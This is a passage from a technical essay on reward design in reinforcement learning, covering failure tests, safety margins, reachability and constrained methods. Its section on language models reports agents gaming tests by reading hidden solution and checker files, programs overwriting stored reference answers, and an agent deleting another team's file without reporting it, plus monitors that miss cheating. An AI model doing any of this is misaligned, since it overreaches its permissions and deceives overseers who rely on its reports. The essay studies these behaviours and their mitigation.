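The agent had first learned from videos of people playing. A version that had learned only from the opening minutes of human games did not exploit the glitch, perhaps because it had a stronger habit of making basic tools properly. Dharna and colleagues suggest that an agent that can already reach the later rewards will stop using the glitch, because a fake table prevents it from earning them. If only the crafting table had been rewarded, the agent would have had no such reason to stop.

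### Failure tests that miss a bad state

A failure test can have the opposite fault and miss harmful behavior. Researchers trained a controller to hold plasma in place inside a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, by adjusting the reactor's magnetic coils. The controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, but it put heavy mechanical strain on the machine by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose.

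The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. A human engineer would have ruled it out from the start, but the agent had no information that strain was bad. The team removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and it learned to control the plasma without them.

A single failure limit can greatly affect how a simulated walking robot learns to move. Episodes usually end when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed this limit while searching for as many different ways of walking as possible. The robot immediately fell over and learned to slide along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

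Removing the limit showed that it had excluded a family of movements that still carried the robot forward. This was not a mistake in a sparse reward, because the researchers removed the limit deliberately and their algorithm rewarded variety. An earlier collection by Lehman and colleagues (2020) describes a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back and moved without using its feet.

### Stopping the failure signal

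Under a failure-only reward, an agent can get the best possible return by doing the task safely or by preventing the event that triggers the penalty.

One of the oldest examples comes from evolution rather than reinforcement learning. In 2001, Wilke and colleagues studied computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. They wanted to block mutations that made copying faster, so they tested each mutant separately and discarded any that copied faster than its parent.

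Copying still became faster over time because the programs had evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying while it ran. Being discarded acted as a failure penalty, which a program could not trigger if it stopped copying during the test.

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play Doom, a shooting game, inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In some runs the agent moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing at it. When a fireball began to form, the agent's movements made it disappear. The trick relied on errors in the imitation, so it would fail in the real game.

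In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders had a head start and the playing area had no edge. They learned to pick up a wall and run away forever behind it, so the seekers could never find them. The researchers enclosed the playing area and added a penalty for leaving it. The agents later found other weaknesses in the physics simulation.

Dharna and colleagues chose cases that were surprising, so their collection cannot show how common such behaviour is. In several cases, the remedy was to change the environment or the available actions without changing the description of success.

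### When a learned model judges success

Some kinds of success are hard to define in code, so designers rely on human judges or a model trained to judge. In one experiment, people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the clips where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

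Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied models that compare an agent's behaviour with a written instruction. Their tasks gave a sparse reward of 1 for reaching the goal. To help the agent get there, they divided each task into instructions and added a reward when a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, scored the behaviour as similar to the current instruction.

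A *false positive* is a reward for behaviour that does not fulfil the instruction, and a *false negative* is a missing reward for behaviour that does. The models produced many false positives, giving high scores even when the researchers reversed the agent's movements, negated the instruction or changed the order of the steps. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to fetch a key and leave the room, but it received rewards for falling off cliffs.

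To compare false negatives with false positives, Huang and colleagues built two artificial reward models from correct information about the subgoals. The first sometimes failed to reward a subgoal. The second rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at a certain percentage of locations on the map. The false positives reduced performance more.

However, the two models did not necessarily contain the same amount of error. Suppose a map has 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals worth 1 each. At a setting of 20 percent, the first model removes about 2 units of correct reward, while the second adds 20 units of false reward, twice the total value of the subgoals. Huang and colleagues also warn that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

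Still, there is a good reason to expect a difference. Suppose a policy succeeds with probability p, each episode ends after one attempt and rewards are not discounted. If the test randomly misses a fraction f of successes, the expected return is

(1 − f)·p·R

If it instead randomly passes a fraction g of unsuccessful attempts, the expected return is

[p + (1 − p)·g]·R

Both increase with p, so the most reliable policy still ranks first under random errors of either kind. The problem is errors that the agent can produce on purpose. A repeatable false positive gives the agent a new way to earn the reward, whereas a repeatable false negative removes one way to succeed and may leave others. In a failure test, missed failures are more dangerous than false alarms because they let the agent cause harm without a penalty.

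Huang and colleagues tried to reduce false positives by making the learned reward sparser. Instead of a graded score, the agent received a one-time reward when the similarity passed a high threshold. A further version, called BiMI, reduced the reward for instructions that the model judged fulfilled too often. The table gives the scores for one of their two reward models, Pixl2R, where higher is better:

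| Reward used in training | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Sparse reward and a bonus for exploring | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Learned reward, graded | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Learned reward, yes or no | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and a bonus for exploring | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

The graded reward did worse than no extra reward in all three environments. On average, it scored 49 percent below the exploration bonus, and the other reward model scored 41 percent below the bonus. In Minigrid, a navigation task, the yes-or-no version scored more than twice as high as the graded reward. In Crafter, a survival game, every version with a learned reward did worse than the sparse reward alone.

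### Language models that have to pass tests

Pass/fail rewards suit programming because a computer can check many answers automatically. A developer can give a language model a reward of 1 if its code passes every test and 0 otherwise. But tests cover only some of the cases that matter, and a model with access to the computer that runs the tests may be able to find the expected answers or interfere with the checking.

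FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to write programs and keeps those that score well. It discovered new mathematical results, but a researcher on the project told Dharna and colleagues that some of its programs changed the stored answer that the system compared their output with.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures such behaviour by altering programming tests so that they contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a violation. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, ran ImpossibleBench on four recent models, which passed between 78 and 100 percent of the impossible tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same models cheated in at most 2 of 100 samples.

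The impossible tasks offer no honest way to pass, so the higher figure does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work. The ranking of models also depends on which shortcut is available. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated least on ImpossibleBench but most on the test designed by Roth and colleagues.

That test adds a folder containing the solution and the checking code to 89 ordinary computer tasks and records whether the agent opens these files. When given no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened them in 34.5 percent of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7 percent. Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks.

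These figures count access to the files, which is not always an attempt to deceive. A note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid reading them, and one agent reported what it had read and offered to redo the task. The monitoring also misses any shortcut that does not involve the folder.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) looked at successful runs on 23 cybersecurity challenges. When the prompt did not discourage cheating, 37.1 percent of successful runs involved it, and 21 of 22 models cheated. Cheating raised scores by as much as five times. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 to 3.4 percent of runs, but they also counted failed runs, so the figures are not directly comparable.

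In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. The table combines rates from the tracker with others that Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
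|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

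Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers harm that a simple success test would miss. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The agent would have passed a test that measured only free space.

### What reduced the cheating

Warnings reduced unintended solutions in most models. Roth and colleagues first added a general instruction to avoid them, which cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5 to 15.9 percent. A warning about a possible information leak lowered it to 5.7 percent. When the prompt told the model not to open solution or test files, the rate fell to zero.

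Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate instead rose from 47.7 to 59.8 percent after the general warning, although chance may explain part of the rise because each figure comes from a single run of 89 tasks. The model still read the folder in 16.3 percent of runs when the prompt explicitly forbade it. Another model took the ban to cover only reading the files and considered other ways of using them.

A specific warning also requires the designer to know about the weakness in advance, so Roth and colleagues regard the general warning as the most realistic case. *Every Model Cheats* similarly found that warnings were an effective first step that took little effort, but eight models still cheated under the strictest prompt. The remaining cheating shifted from looking up answers online to probing the systems that ran the test, so the paper recommends also restricting what agents can access.

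Newer models often cheat less. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models had cheating rates between 8.0 and 19.5 percent, compared with 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These comparisons do not show which changes in training caused the drop.

Developers also have reason to catch faulty tests before training. Faisal describes an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

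Finding the cheating requires another test, which can also make mistakes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model as a monitor to read records of what agents did, and treats its counts as minimum estimates because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, but this could not recover cases its software had missed. If a developer used such a monitor to penalise cheating during training, an agent would receive no penalty for cheating in ways the monitor missed.

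## Making the agent keep its distance from failure

Even a correct failure test gives the agent no reason to keep its distance from failure. In the windless corridor with safe cells 1 to 5, an agent that sits beside a failure cell forever gets the same return as one that stays in the middle. Potential-based shaping cannot break this tie because it does not change which policies are optimal. To get a safety margin, the designer has to change what the agent maximises or the conditions it trains in.

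### Enlarging the failure region

The simplest change is to count states near failure as failures too. If the designer adds cells 1 and 5 to the corridor's failure region, the agent has to stay in cells 2, 3 and 4. Control engineers call this *constraint tightening*. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues describe it as the main way classical robust control guarantees safety in the worst case.

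The reward stays sparse, and the designer only has to choose the width of the buffer. But the original problem returns at the new boundary, where cell 2 is as good as cell 3. If the task favours positions further left, the agent will settle in cell 2. The buffer only guarantees a distance from failure equal to its width, so the designer needs some idea of how large the disturbances will be.

A buffer measured in distance can also give a moving machine less protection than a stationary one. Suppose the cart that can slow by 2 metres per second every second has a 10-centimetre buffer at each end of its track. When parked at the edge of a buffer, it can survive a shove that adds 0.63 metres per second towards the end. When crossing the middle at 3.03 metres per second, it can just stop before the buffer, but a shove that adds 0.07 metres per second would send it into the real end.

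Buffers also reduce the space an agent can use. A robot 50 centimetres wide can pass through an 80-centimetre doorway with 15 centimetres to spare on each side, but not if it must keep a 20-centimetre buffer on each side.

Ending the episode when the agent enters the buffer can also harm training, because the agent never practises getting out and may behave badly when a real gust pushes it in. The designer can instead let the episode continue and penalize the agent for every step it spends in the buffer.

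### Charging for closeness

To keep their cart away from the ends of the track, Lange and colleagues gave it an extra penalty in a strip near each end. A designer can also make the penalty grow gradually as the agent gets closer to failure. The designer must then choose how to measure closeness and how heavily to weigh it against the task.

The cliff walk shows the trade-off. Without slips, the route along the edge takes 13 steps, the route one row higher takes 15 and the route along the top takes 17. Suppose each step costs 1, each visit to a square directly above the cliff costs an extra k, and each visit to a square in the next row up costs an extra k/4. The total costs are:

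| k | Along the edge | One row higher | Top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **13** | 15 | 17 |
| 0.2 | **15** | 15.5 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 18 | **16.25** | 17 |
| 1 | 23 | 17.5 | **17** |

The agent leaves the edge when k exceeds about 0.27 and moves to the top row when k exceeds 0.8. Doubling the step cost doubles both thresholds, so a change meant to make the agent faster can also move it back to the edge.

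The margin also depends on the length of the cliff. With k = 1, the agent takes the top row past a cliff ten squares long. Past a cliff one square long, the same agent walks along the edge, because that route has a summed cost of 5 and the next route has a summed cost of 6.25. The summed cost measures how long the agent stays near the cliff, although a single step there may be enough to fall.

A large penalty for being close to failure can make failure attractive, just as a step penalty can. If an agent faces 30 more steps through a narrow passage, at a penalty of 5 each, it does better to crash if a crash ends the episode with a penalty of 100.

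### Scoring the worst moment

Another approach is to judge the whole path by its closest approach to failure. Let g(s) be the distance from state s to the failure region, with negative values inside the region. The two objectives are then

Summed return: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Worst moment: M = min{g(s₀), g(s₁), g(s₂), …}

This objective comes from *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a part of control theory that works out which states a system can reach or avoid. For a system without random disturbances, *CrossSafe* (2026) defines the value of a state as the highest M that any policy can achieve from it. This value satisfies

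V(s) = min{g(s), max V(s′)}

where the maximum is over the agent's actions and s′ is the next state. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. A positive value is the smallest distance the agent will have to accept, now or later. This handles momentum correctly: a cart speeding through the middle of the track has a negative value if it can no longer stop.

The equation has false solutions, which makes it hard to learn from. In the windless corridor, g is 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1 in the five safe cells. An agent in cell 3 can stay there, so that cell's value should be 3. But a value of 1 in every safe cell also satisfies the equation, and an algorithm that starts with those values will never correct them.

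Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, used a discounted version:

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min{g(s), max V(s′)}

This can be read as a chance of 1 − γ that the episode stops now and the agent is scored on its current distance. With γ = 0.9, one update raises the false value in cell 3 from 1 to 1.2, the next raises it to 1.38, and further updates bring it to 3. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact and numerical solutions and learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, while standard grid methods can handle only about five.

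However, discounting can make a state look safe even when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a machine is sliding towards failure and cannot stop. Its distance from failure is 4, 3, 2 and 1 on successive steps, then stays at −1. The discounted value at the start is +0.25 with γ = 0.9 and −0.86 with γ = 0.99. Designers therefore usually raise γ towards 1 during training.

The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists discounting among the unsolved problems and notes that these methods need many samples. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an update that keeps the boundary between the two kinds of state correct despite the discount.

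The worst-moment objective also creates ties. An agent that starts in cell 1 has already had its worst moment, so it scores 1 whether it stays there or walks to the middle.

### Reaching a goal as well

An agent that only maximises its distance from failure has no reason to do anything else. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* adds a goal. Let l(s) be how far inside the success region the agent is, with negative values outside it. If the agent arrives at step τ, its score is the smaller of l(s_τ) and its smallest distance from failure up to that step. It may pick the τ that gives the highest score. With the paper's signs reversed so that higher is better, the discounted update is

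V(s) = (1 − γ)·min{l(s), g(s)} + γ·min{g(s), max{l(s), max V(s′)}}

The inner maximum lets the agent either count its current position as the arrival or continue. The outer minimum prevents a later success from making up for an earlier close call. If the solution is exact, a positive value means the agent can reach the goal safely, whatever the discount factor.

The size of the goal limits how large a safety margin the score can reward. If the success region is a circle with a radius of 5 centimetres, the score can never exceed 5 centimetres, so the agent gains nothing by staying farther than that from obstacles. Multiplying l by a constant greater than 1 raises this limit without changing which states count as success.

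The 2021 paper compared this objective with a sparse reward on a task where a particle moves steadily upwards and can steer left or right around obstacles. The sparse reward was 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 1, training on the sparse reward produced a similar map of safe starting points, but the particle often passed close to the obstacles. Training on the worst moment kept the particle away from them.

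In a harder course with two thin obstacles, agents trained with the sparse reward failed to steer around the obstacles from the central area, even when collisions ended the training episodes. The discount factor was 0.95 for the sparse reward and 0.9999 for the other objective, which may explain part of the difference in success. The difference in clearance is expected because only one of the objectives includes distance.

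The guarantee no longer holds with neural networks. The network wrongly predicted success at rates of 6.6 and 7.9 percent in two versions of a simulated car, and 20 percent in a lunar lander. For the car, the researchers removed these errors by simulating the learned policy before trusting a prediction, which requires an accurate simulator.

A formula built from minimums and maximums creates a margin only with a distance function. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar update with a failure function that has one value inside the failure region and another everywhere else. The resulting value gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal safely. Two paths with the same probability of success are equally safe by this measure, even if one passes much closer to an obstacle.

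### Warning a humanoid robot before it falls

Another practical weakness of the discounted update is that it carries information about a failure back only one step at a time. The method in *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks ahead a random number of steps, about 100 on average, and learns from the worst moment in that stretch.

They tested this on a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. A separate policy controlled the robot, and the learned value only had to warn of a coming failure. The table gives the share of the available warning time that each method achieved:

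| Test | One-step update | Longer look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 22% | 99.98% |
| Simulation, moving obstacles | 23% | 99.4% |
| Real robot, pushes | 62% | 81% |
| Real robot, thrown balls | 14% | 74% |

On simulated flat ground, the one-step method also classed 49 percent of the states that led to failure as safe, compared with 0.2 percent for the new method. On the real robot, the new method still missed 20 percent of such states in tests with pushes and 31 percent in tests with thrown balls. Chen and colleagues did not train a controller to maximise this value, so they tested how well it measures safety but not whether a robot can learn to keep its distance from failure.

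The distance function took some design work. For balance, it combined the robot's height and the tilt of its body. For thrown balls, the part that measured distance stayed constant until a ball came within twice a chosen minimum distance, then rose until the ball reached that minimum. Designers can use this objective only if they can measure such quantities.

### Training with disturbances

If no distance function is available, the designer can keep the sparse reward and make the training conditions harder. Suppose gusts hit the corridor on 10 percent of moves, equally often from each side, and each pushes the agent two cells. An agent that tries to stay in cell 2 lasts 21 steps on average. One that tries to stay in cell 3 lasts 220, because only two gusts in quick succession can push it out. With these gusts, a failure penalty alone is enough to make the agent prefer the middle.

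Random disturbances affect the expected return in proportion to how often they occur. If these gusts hit on only 0.1 percent of moves, staying in cell 2 lowers the expected return by about 0.05 with γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1. An extra task reward of just 0.001 per step in cell 2 adds about 0.1 in total, so the agent stays there despite the risk. The designer can make gusts more common in training than in reality, but must then decide how much more common.

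Training against an adversary removes this dependence on frequency. A second agent chooses the disturbances and tries to make the first one fail, so a rare gust counts as much as a common one. The designer still has to limit the adversary's strength, because an adversary that can push the agent two cells on every move can force a failure within two steps from anywhere in the corridor, whatever the agent's policy. Massiani and colleagues also note that this approach requires specialised algorithms and training a second agent.

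An agent that beats a learned adversary in training may still have flaws that the adversary was too weak to expose. In the 2021 reach-avoid paper, the researchers trained two simulated cars against each other, an attacker trying to reach a target and a defender trying to catch the attacker first. They then replaced the defender's learned policy with an exhaustive search over 59,049 sequences of turns. From starting points where the attacker had beaten the learned defender, the searching defender stopped it 33 percent of the time.

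Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, combine an adversary with the worst-moment objective and an ordinary task reward. When γ is close to 1, the value of an action is roughly

min{task value, K × safety value}

The safety value is the worst-moment value of the agent's current policy, and K is a constant the designer chooses. High future rewards cannot make up for a negative safety value, because the smaller term determines the result.

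They tested the method on 11 simulated tasks, eight of which had a speed limit, while an adversary disturbed the robots. The agent averaged zero violations per episode in seven tasks and at most 0.03 in the other four. A safety filter, a separate controller that overrides the agent's actions near danger, also had no violations in seven tasks, but it earned less task reward than the method in ten of the 11.

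The size of K affects the margin. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the theory shows that the safety term cannot affect a policy whose unscaled safety value stays above 101/K. With K = 1,000, this threshold is about 0.1, or 10 centimetres if the distance is in metres. Rao and colleagues recommend setting K as high as practical so that safety interferes as little as possible with the task, but a designer who wants a wide margin may prefer a lower value. The researchers counted violations in their tests but did not report how close the robots came to the limit.

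### Rewarding open options

The remaining method needs neither a distance function nor a model of the disturbances. It adds a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available actions. The entropy is zero if the agent always picks the same action and ln n if it picks equally among n actions. The agent then maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ·(rₜ₊₁ + α·Hₜ) ]

where Hₜ is the entropy of its choice at step t and α, the *temperature*, sets the size of the bonus. Researchers usually add this bonus to encourage exploration during training. Massiani and colleagues study its effect on the final policy when failure also carries a penalty.

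In the windless corridor, an agent in cell 3 has three safe actions and can earn an entropy of up to ln 3, or 1.10, per step. An agent in cell 1 is next to failure and cannot safely move left, so it can earn at most ln 2, or 0.69, per step.

The effect spreads outwards from the boundary. Moving from cell 2 to cell 1 is safe, but it leads to a state with fewer options, so the agent makes that move less often. This lowers the entropy available in cell 2, which in turn makes cell 2 slightly less attractive than cell 3. With γ = 0.9 and unsafe moves ruled out, the best policy is:

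| Cell | Move left | Stay | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruled out | 38% | 62% |
| 2 | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| 3 | 32% | 36% | 32% |

Cells 4 and 5 mirror cells 2 and 1. An agent that always takes the policy's most likely action (its *mode*) walks to cell 3 and stays there. The temperature does not affect this, because every safe step has the same reward and even a small bonus breaks the tie.

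When pursuing the task leads the agent towards failure, the temperature determines how the agent balances reward against entropy. At a temperature of zero, it maximises reward alone. Massiani and colleagues prove that raising the temperature never lowers the policy's total expected entropy, and that the policy approaches the one that maximises entropy alone as the temperature increases.

### How the penalty and temperature interact

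In practice the designer does not know which actions are unsafe, so a failure penalty has to discourage them. Without the entropy bonus, a large enough finite penalty can rule out avoidable failures, as Massiani and colleagues showed earlier. With the bonus, every action has a nonzero probability of being chosen, however bad it is. At temperature α, an action whose value is x below that of the best action is e^(−x/α) times as likely to be chosen. If x = 5, this ratio is 0.7 percent at a temperature of 1 but 8 percent at a temperature of 2.

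Their new theorem shows that a finite penalty can still bring the policy as close as the designer wants to the best policy that never fails. For any positive temperature and any small number δ, every penalty above some threshold keeps the probability of each unsafe action at or below δ. The probabilities of the safe actions also come as close as desired to those of the best policy that never fails.

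A small δ may not be enough over a long run. An agent that picks an unsafe action with probability 0.1 percent on each of 1,000 steps has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once. The researchers therefore use the mode after training, and prove that it is safe once δ is small enough. These proofs assume that the set of states is finite and that an action taken in a given state always has the same result.

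The theorem covers safety without disturbances. For the claim that the mode also survives disturbances, Massiani and colleagues rely on experiments.

### The cliff, the pendulum and the hopper

The first experiment used a small grid with a three-square cliff in the bottom row and a target along the right-hand side. The agent received a penalty of 1 for each step before it reached the target. As the temperature rose, the agent's most likely path moved further from the cliff and took longer. When the agent maximised entropy alone, it went from the left side to the top-left corner and did not head for the target.

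In a version where the agent could fall, the penalty had to grow with the temperature to remain large enough. An agent stuck in the cliff still had all four actions available, so it kept collecting the entropy bonus. With γ = 0.95, that bonus was worth up to about 28 times the temperature.

The researchers also trained 25 agents at each temperature on the pendulum task with the 40-degree target. The table gives the share of test episodes without failure after they added random noise to the motor:

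| Temperature | Noise up to 50% of motor's maximum | Up to 80% | Up to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 92% | 61% |

The safer agents earned less task reward, because they kept the pendulum further from the target.

Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, showed a similar trend with more variation. With noise of up to half the maximum motor input, the success rate rose from 31 percent at a temperature of 0.1 to 95 percent at 0.9, then fell to 83 percent at 1.0. At higher temperatures the robots hopped more slowly, and some learned to stand still and collect the living bonus. The test measures only whether the robot avoids failure, so part of the improvement may come from robots that stood still instead of hopping.

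Entropy can also steer an agent away from success. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent picks a number between −1 and 1 at each step. One route always ends in a loss of 1. The other gives a reward of 1 if the agent's next number is between −0.1 and 0.1, and a loss of 20 otherwise.

A precise agent should take the second route. But at a temperature of 1, the narrow range of good actions lowers the entropy so much that this route is worth about −0.61, while the certain loss is worth −0.31. The agent chooses the loss unless the temperature is below about 0.87. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with a simulated quadrotor. SAC, a popular algorithm with an entropy bonus, failed to learn to fly it under realistic physics, while PPO, which is outside this family, succeeded.

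The type of disturbance also matters. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) added noise to what the agent observes. Entropy regularisation made performance more robust in both systems tested, but in one the benefit shrank above a certain temperature.

### The five methods in the corridor

The corridor makes the methods easy to compare. Suppose the agent starts in cell 3, there is no wind after training, and the failure penalty is large. In one version, the agent has no other task. In the other, it earns 0.20 per step in cell 1, 0.15 in cell 2, 0.10 in cell 3, 0.05 in cell 4 and nothing in cell 5, which encourages it to move left.

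| Method | Where the agent settles, no task | With the pull to the left | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure penalty only | Any cell | 1 | Failure region |
| One-cell buffer | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | Width of the buffer |
| Cost of 0.2 in cells 1 and 5, 0.1 in cells 2 and 4 | 3 | 3 | Closeness and its price |
| Worst moment only | 3 | 3 | Distance function |
| Training with one-cell wind from both sides | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 | Type and size of disturbance |
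| Training with two-cell gusts on 10% of moves | 3 | 3 | Type, size and frequency of disturbance |
| Entropy bonus, γ = 0.9 | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 at temperatures of 0.1, 1 and 5 | Temperature |

The buffer and the one-cell wind lead to the same margin, but the agent trained in the wind has also practised recovering from cell 1. The closeness cost works only while it outweighs the pull. Halving it makes cells 1, 2 and 3 equally good, and lowering it further makes the agent settle beside failure. The worst-moment objective is unaffected by the pull because it leaves out the task reward, so a designer who wants the agent to do useful work has to add a goal or a task value to it.

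## Constraints and logical specifications instead of one summed reward

When a reward adds success and failure together, enough success can make up for any amount of failure. At γ = 0.99, the robot choosing between a fast route that fails 5 percent of the time and a slow route that never fails takes the fast one unless the failure penalty exceeds about 4. Some designers would rather set a limit on failure that applies regardless of what the agent could gain by exceeding it, which they can do by keeping success and failure as separate quantities.

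### A limit on failure

In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the agent maximises its expected return subject to a limit on a separate expected cost:

maximise E[G] subject to E[C] ≤ d

The constrained problem is to maximize E[G], the expected return from success rewards and step costs, while keeping E[C], the expected total cost of an episode, at or below a limit d. If entering the failure region adds 1 to C and nothing else adds to it, the undiscounted E[C] is the probability of failure. A limit of d = 0.02 then allows failure in one episode out of 50. A designer can limit other quantities, such as fuel use, in the same way.

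With a constraint, the designer can limit the failure rate to 2 percent directly instead of guessing which penalty produces that rate. Multiplying the success reward by ten does not change which policies the constraint permits. With a summed reward, the designer would also have to multiply the failure penalty by ten to keep the same trade-off between success and failure.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

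A common way to solve this problem, the *Lagrangian method*, turns the limit back into a penalty and searches for the right size during training. The agent maximises

E[G] − λ(E[C] − d)

where λ, the *multiplier*, is the current price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Improve the policy, using the reward minus λ times the cost.
2. Measure the policy's average cost and change λ to max{0, λ + η(E[C] − d)}, where η is a step size.

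The multiplier λ rises while the agent's failure rate is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the two-route example, let R = 1, the failure limit be 2 percent and η = 10. If the agent always finds the better route for the current λ, it takes the fast route while λ is below 3.84 and the slow route while λ is above it. Each round on the fast route raises λ by 0.3, and each round on the slow route lowers it by 0.2.

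Starting from zero, λ passes 3.84 after 13 rounds, and the agent switches to the slow route. From then on it alternates between the routes, taking the fast one in two of every five rounds. The failure rate averages exactly 2 percent, but training may stop on a policy that fails 5 percent of the time or on one that never fails, even though some failures are allowed.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, a 2026 paper, reduces such oscillation by treating training as a feedback loop. A controller estimates the disturbances in the measured cost and compensates for them when it updates λ. The ordinary update is a special case of this method. The researchers have tested the method only in simulation.

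The multiplier can also grow without bound if no policy meets the limit. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives each state its own multiplier, which tends to infinity in states where failure is unavoidable, and suggests capping the multipliers at a large value.

The right bound depends on the task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts λ while a trained agent is in use. For each task, the researchers chose the largest tested bound that kept the return above 75 percent of what it was without a multiplier. The chosen bound was 1 for the DarkRoom task, 10 for two robot tasks and 30 for two others.

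### Why a fixed penalty cannot guarantee a 1 percent risk

Massiani and colleagues use a two-state example to show that the algorithm does not cause the difficulty. The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or move to a failure state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01.

Let θ be the probability that the agent moves. Massiani and colleagues treat moving as a single choice, so the expected reward and the risk are both 0.1θ. The risk limit restricts θ to at most 0.1, so the best permitted policy moves exactly 10 percent of the time.

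Now replace the limit with a failure penalty P, which arrives one step after the reward. The expected return is

0.1θ(1 − 0.1P)

| Penalty | Best probability of moving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 1 | The agent always fails |
| Exactly 10 | Anything from 0 to 1 | Every policy has a return of 0 |
| Above 10 | 0 | The agent never fails and never earns the reward |

At the critical penalty, the policy the designer wants ties with one that always fails and one that never fails, so training could produce any of them. The critical penalty is 10 for every other limit between 0 and 0.1 too, so setting the penalty to 10 does not specify which limit the designer chose. If the penalty arrived at the same time as the reward, the critical penalty would fall to 1, but the policies would still tie.

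*Strong duality* guarantees that, at the critical penalty, at least one optimal policy also solves the constrained problem, but training may not find that policy. This problem doesn't arise when the limit is zero, because the agent then only has to stay inside the viability kernel. Ruling out every action that leaves the kernel gives an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any sufficiently large penalty has the same effect.

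For limits above zero, *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) makes the multiplier part of the agent's state and keeps updating it after training. In the two-route example, such an agent would take the fast route whenever λ was below 3.84 and the slow route otherwise. The switching that spoiled the final policy earlier now produces the right mixture of routes over many runs.

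### A cost for known ways of cheating

A separate cost can also discourage an agent from exploiting a faulty success test. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a bin. A robot can vacuum up one patch at a time and carry it to the bin, or hide a patch under a rug. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that look clean, but the true objective is to deliver dirt to the bin.

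Tests with two hand-written policies showed that the sensor score did not distinguish cleaning dirt from hiding it. Over 20 random layouts, a policy that covered all the dirt had an average sensor score of 24.0 and delivered no patches. A policy that cleaned the dirt scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 patches.

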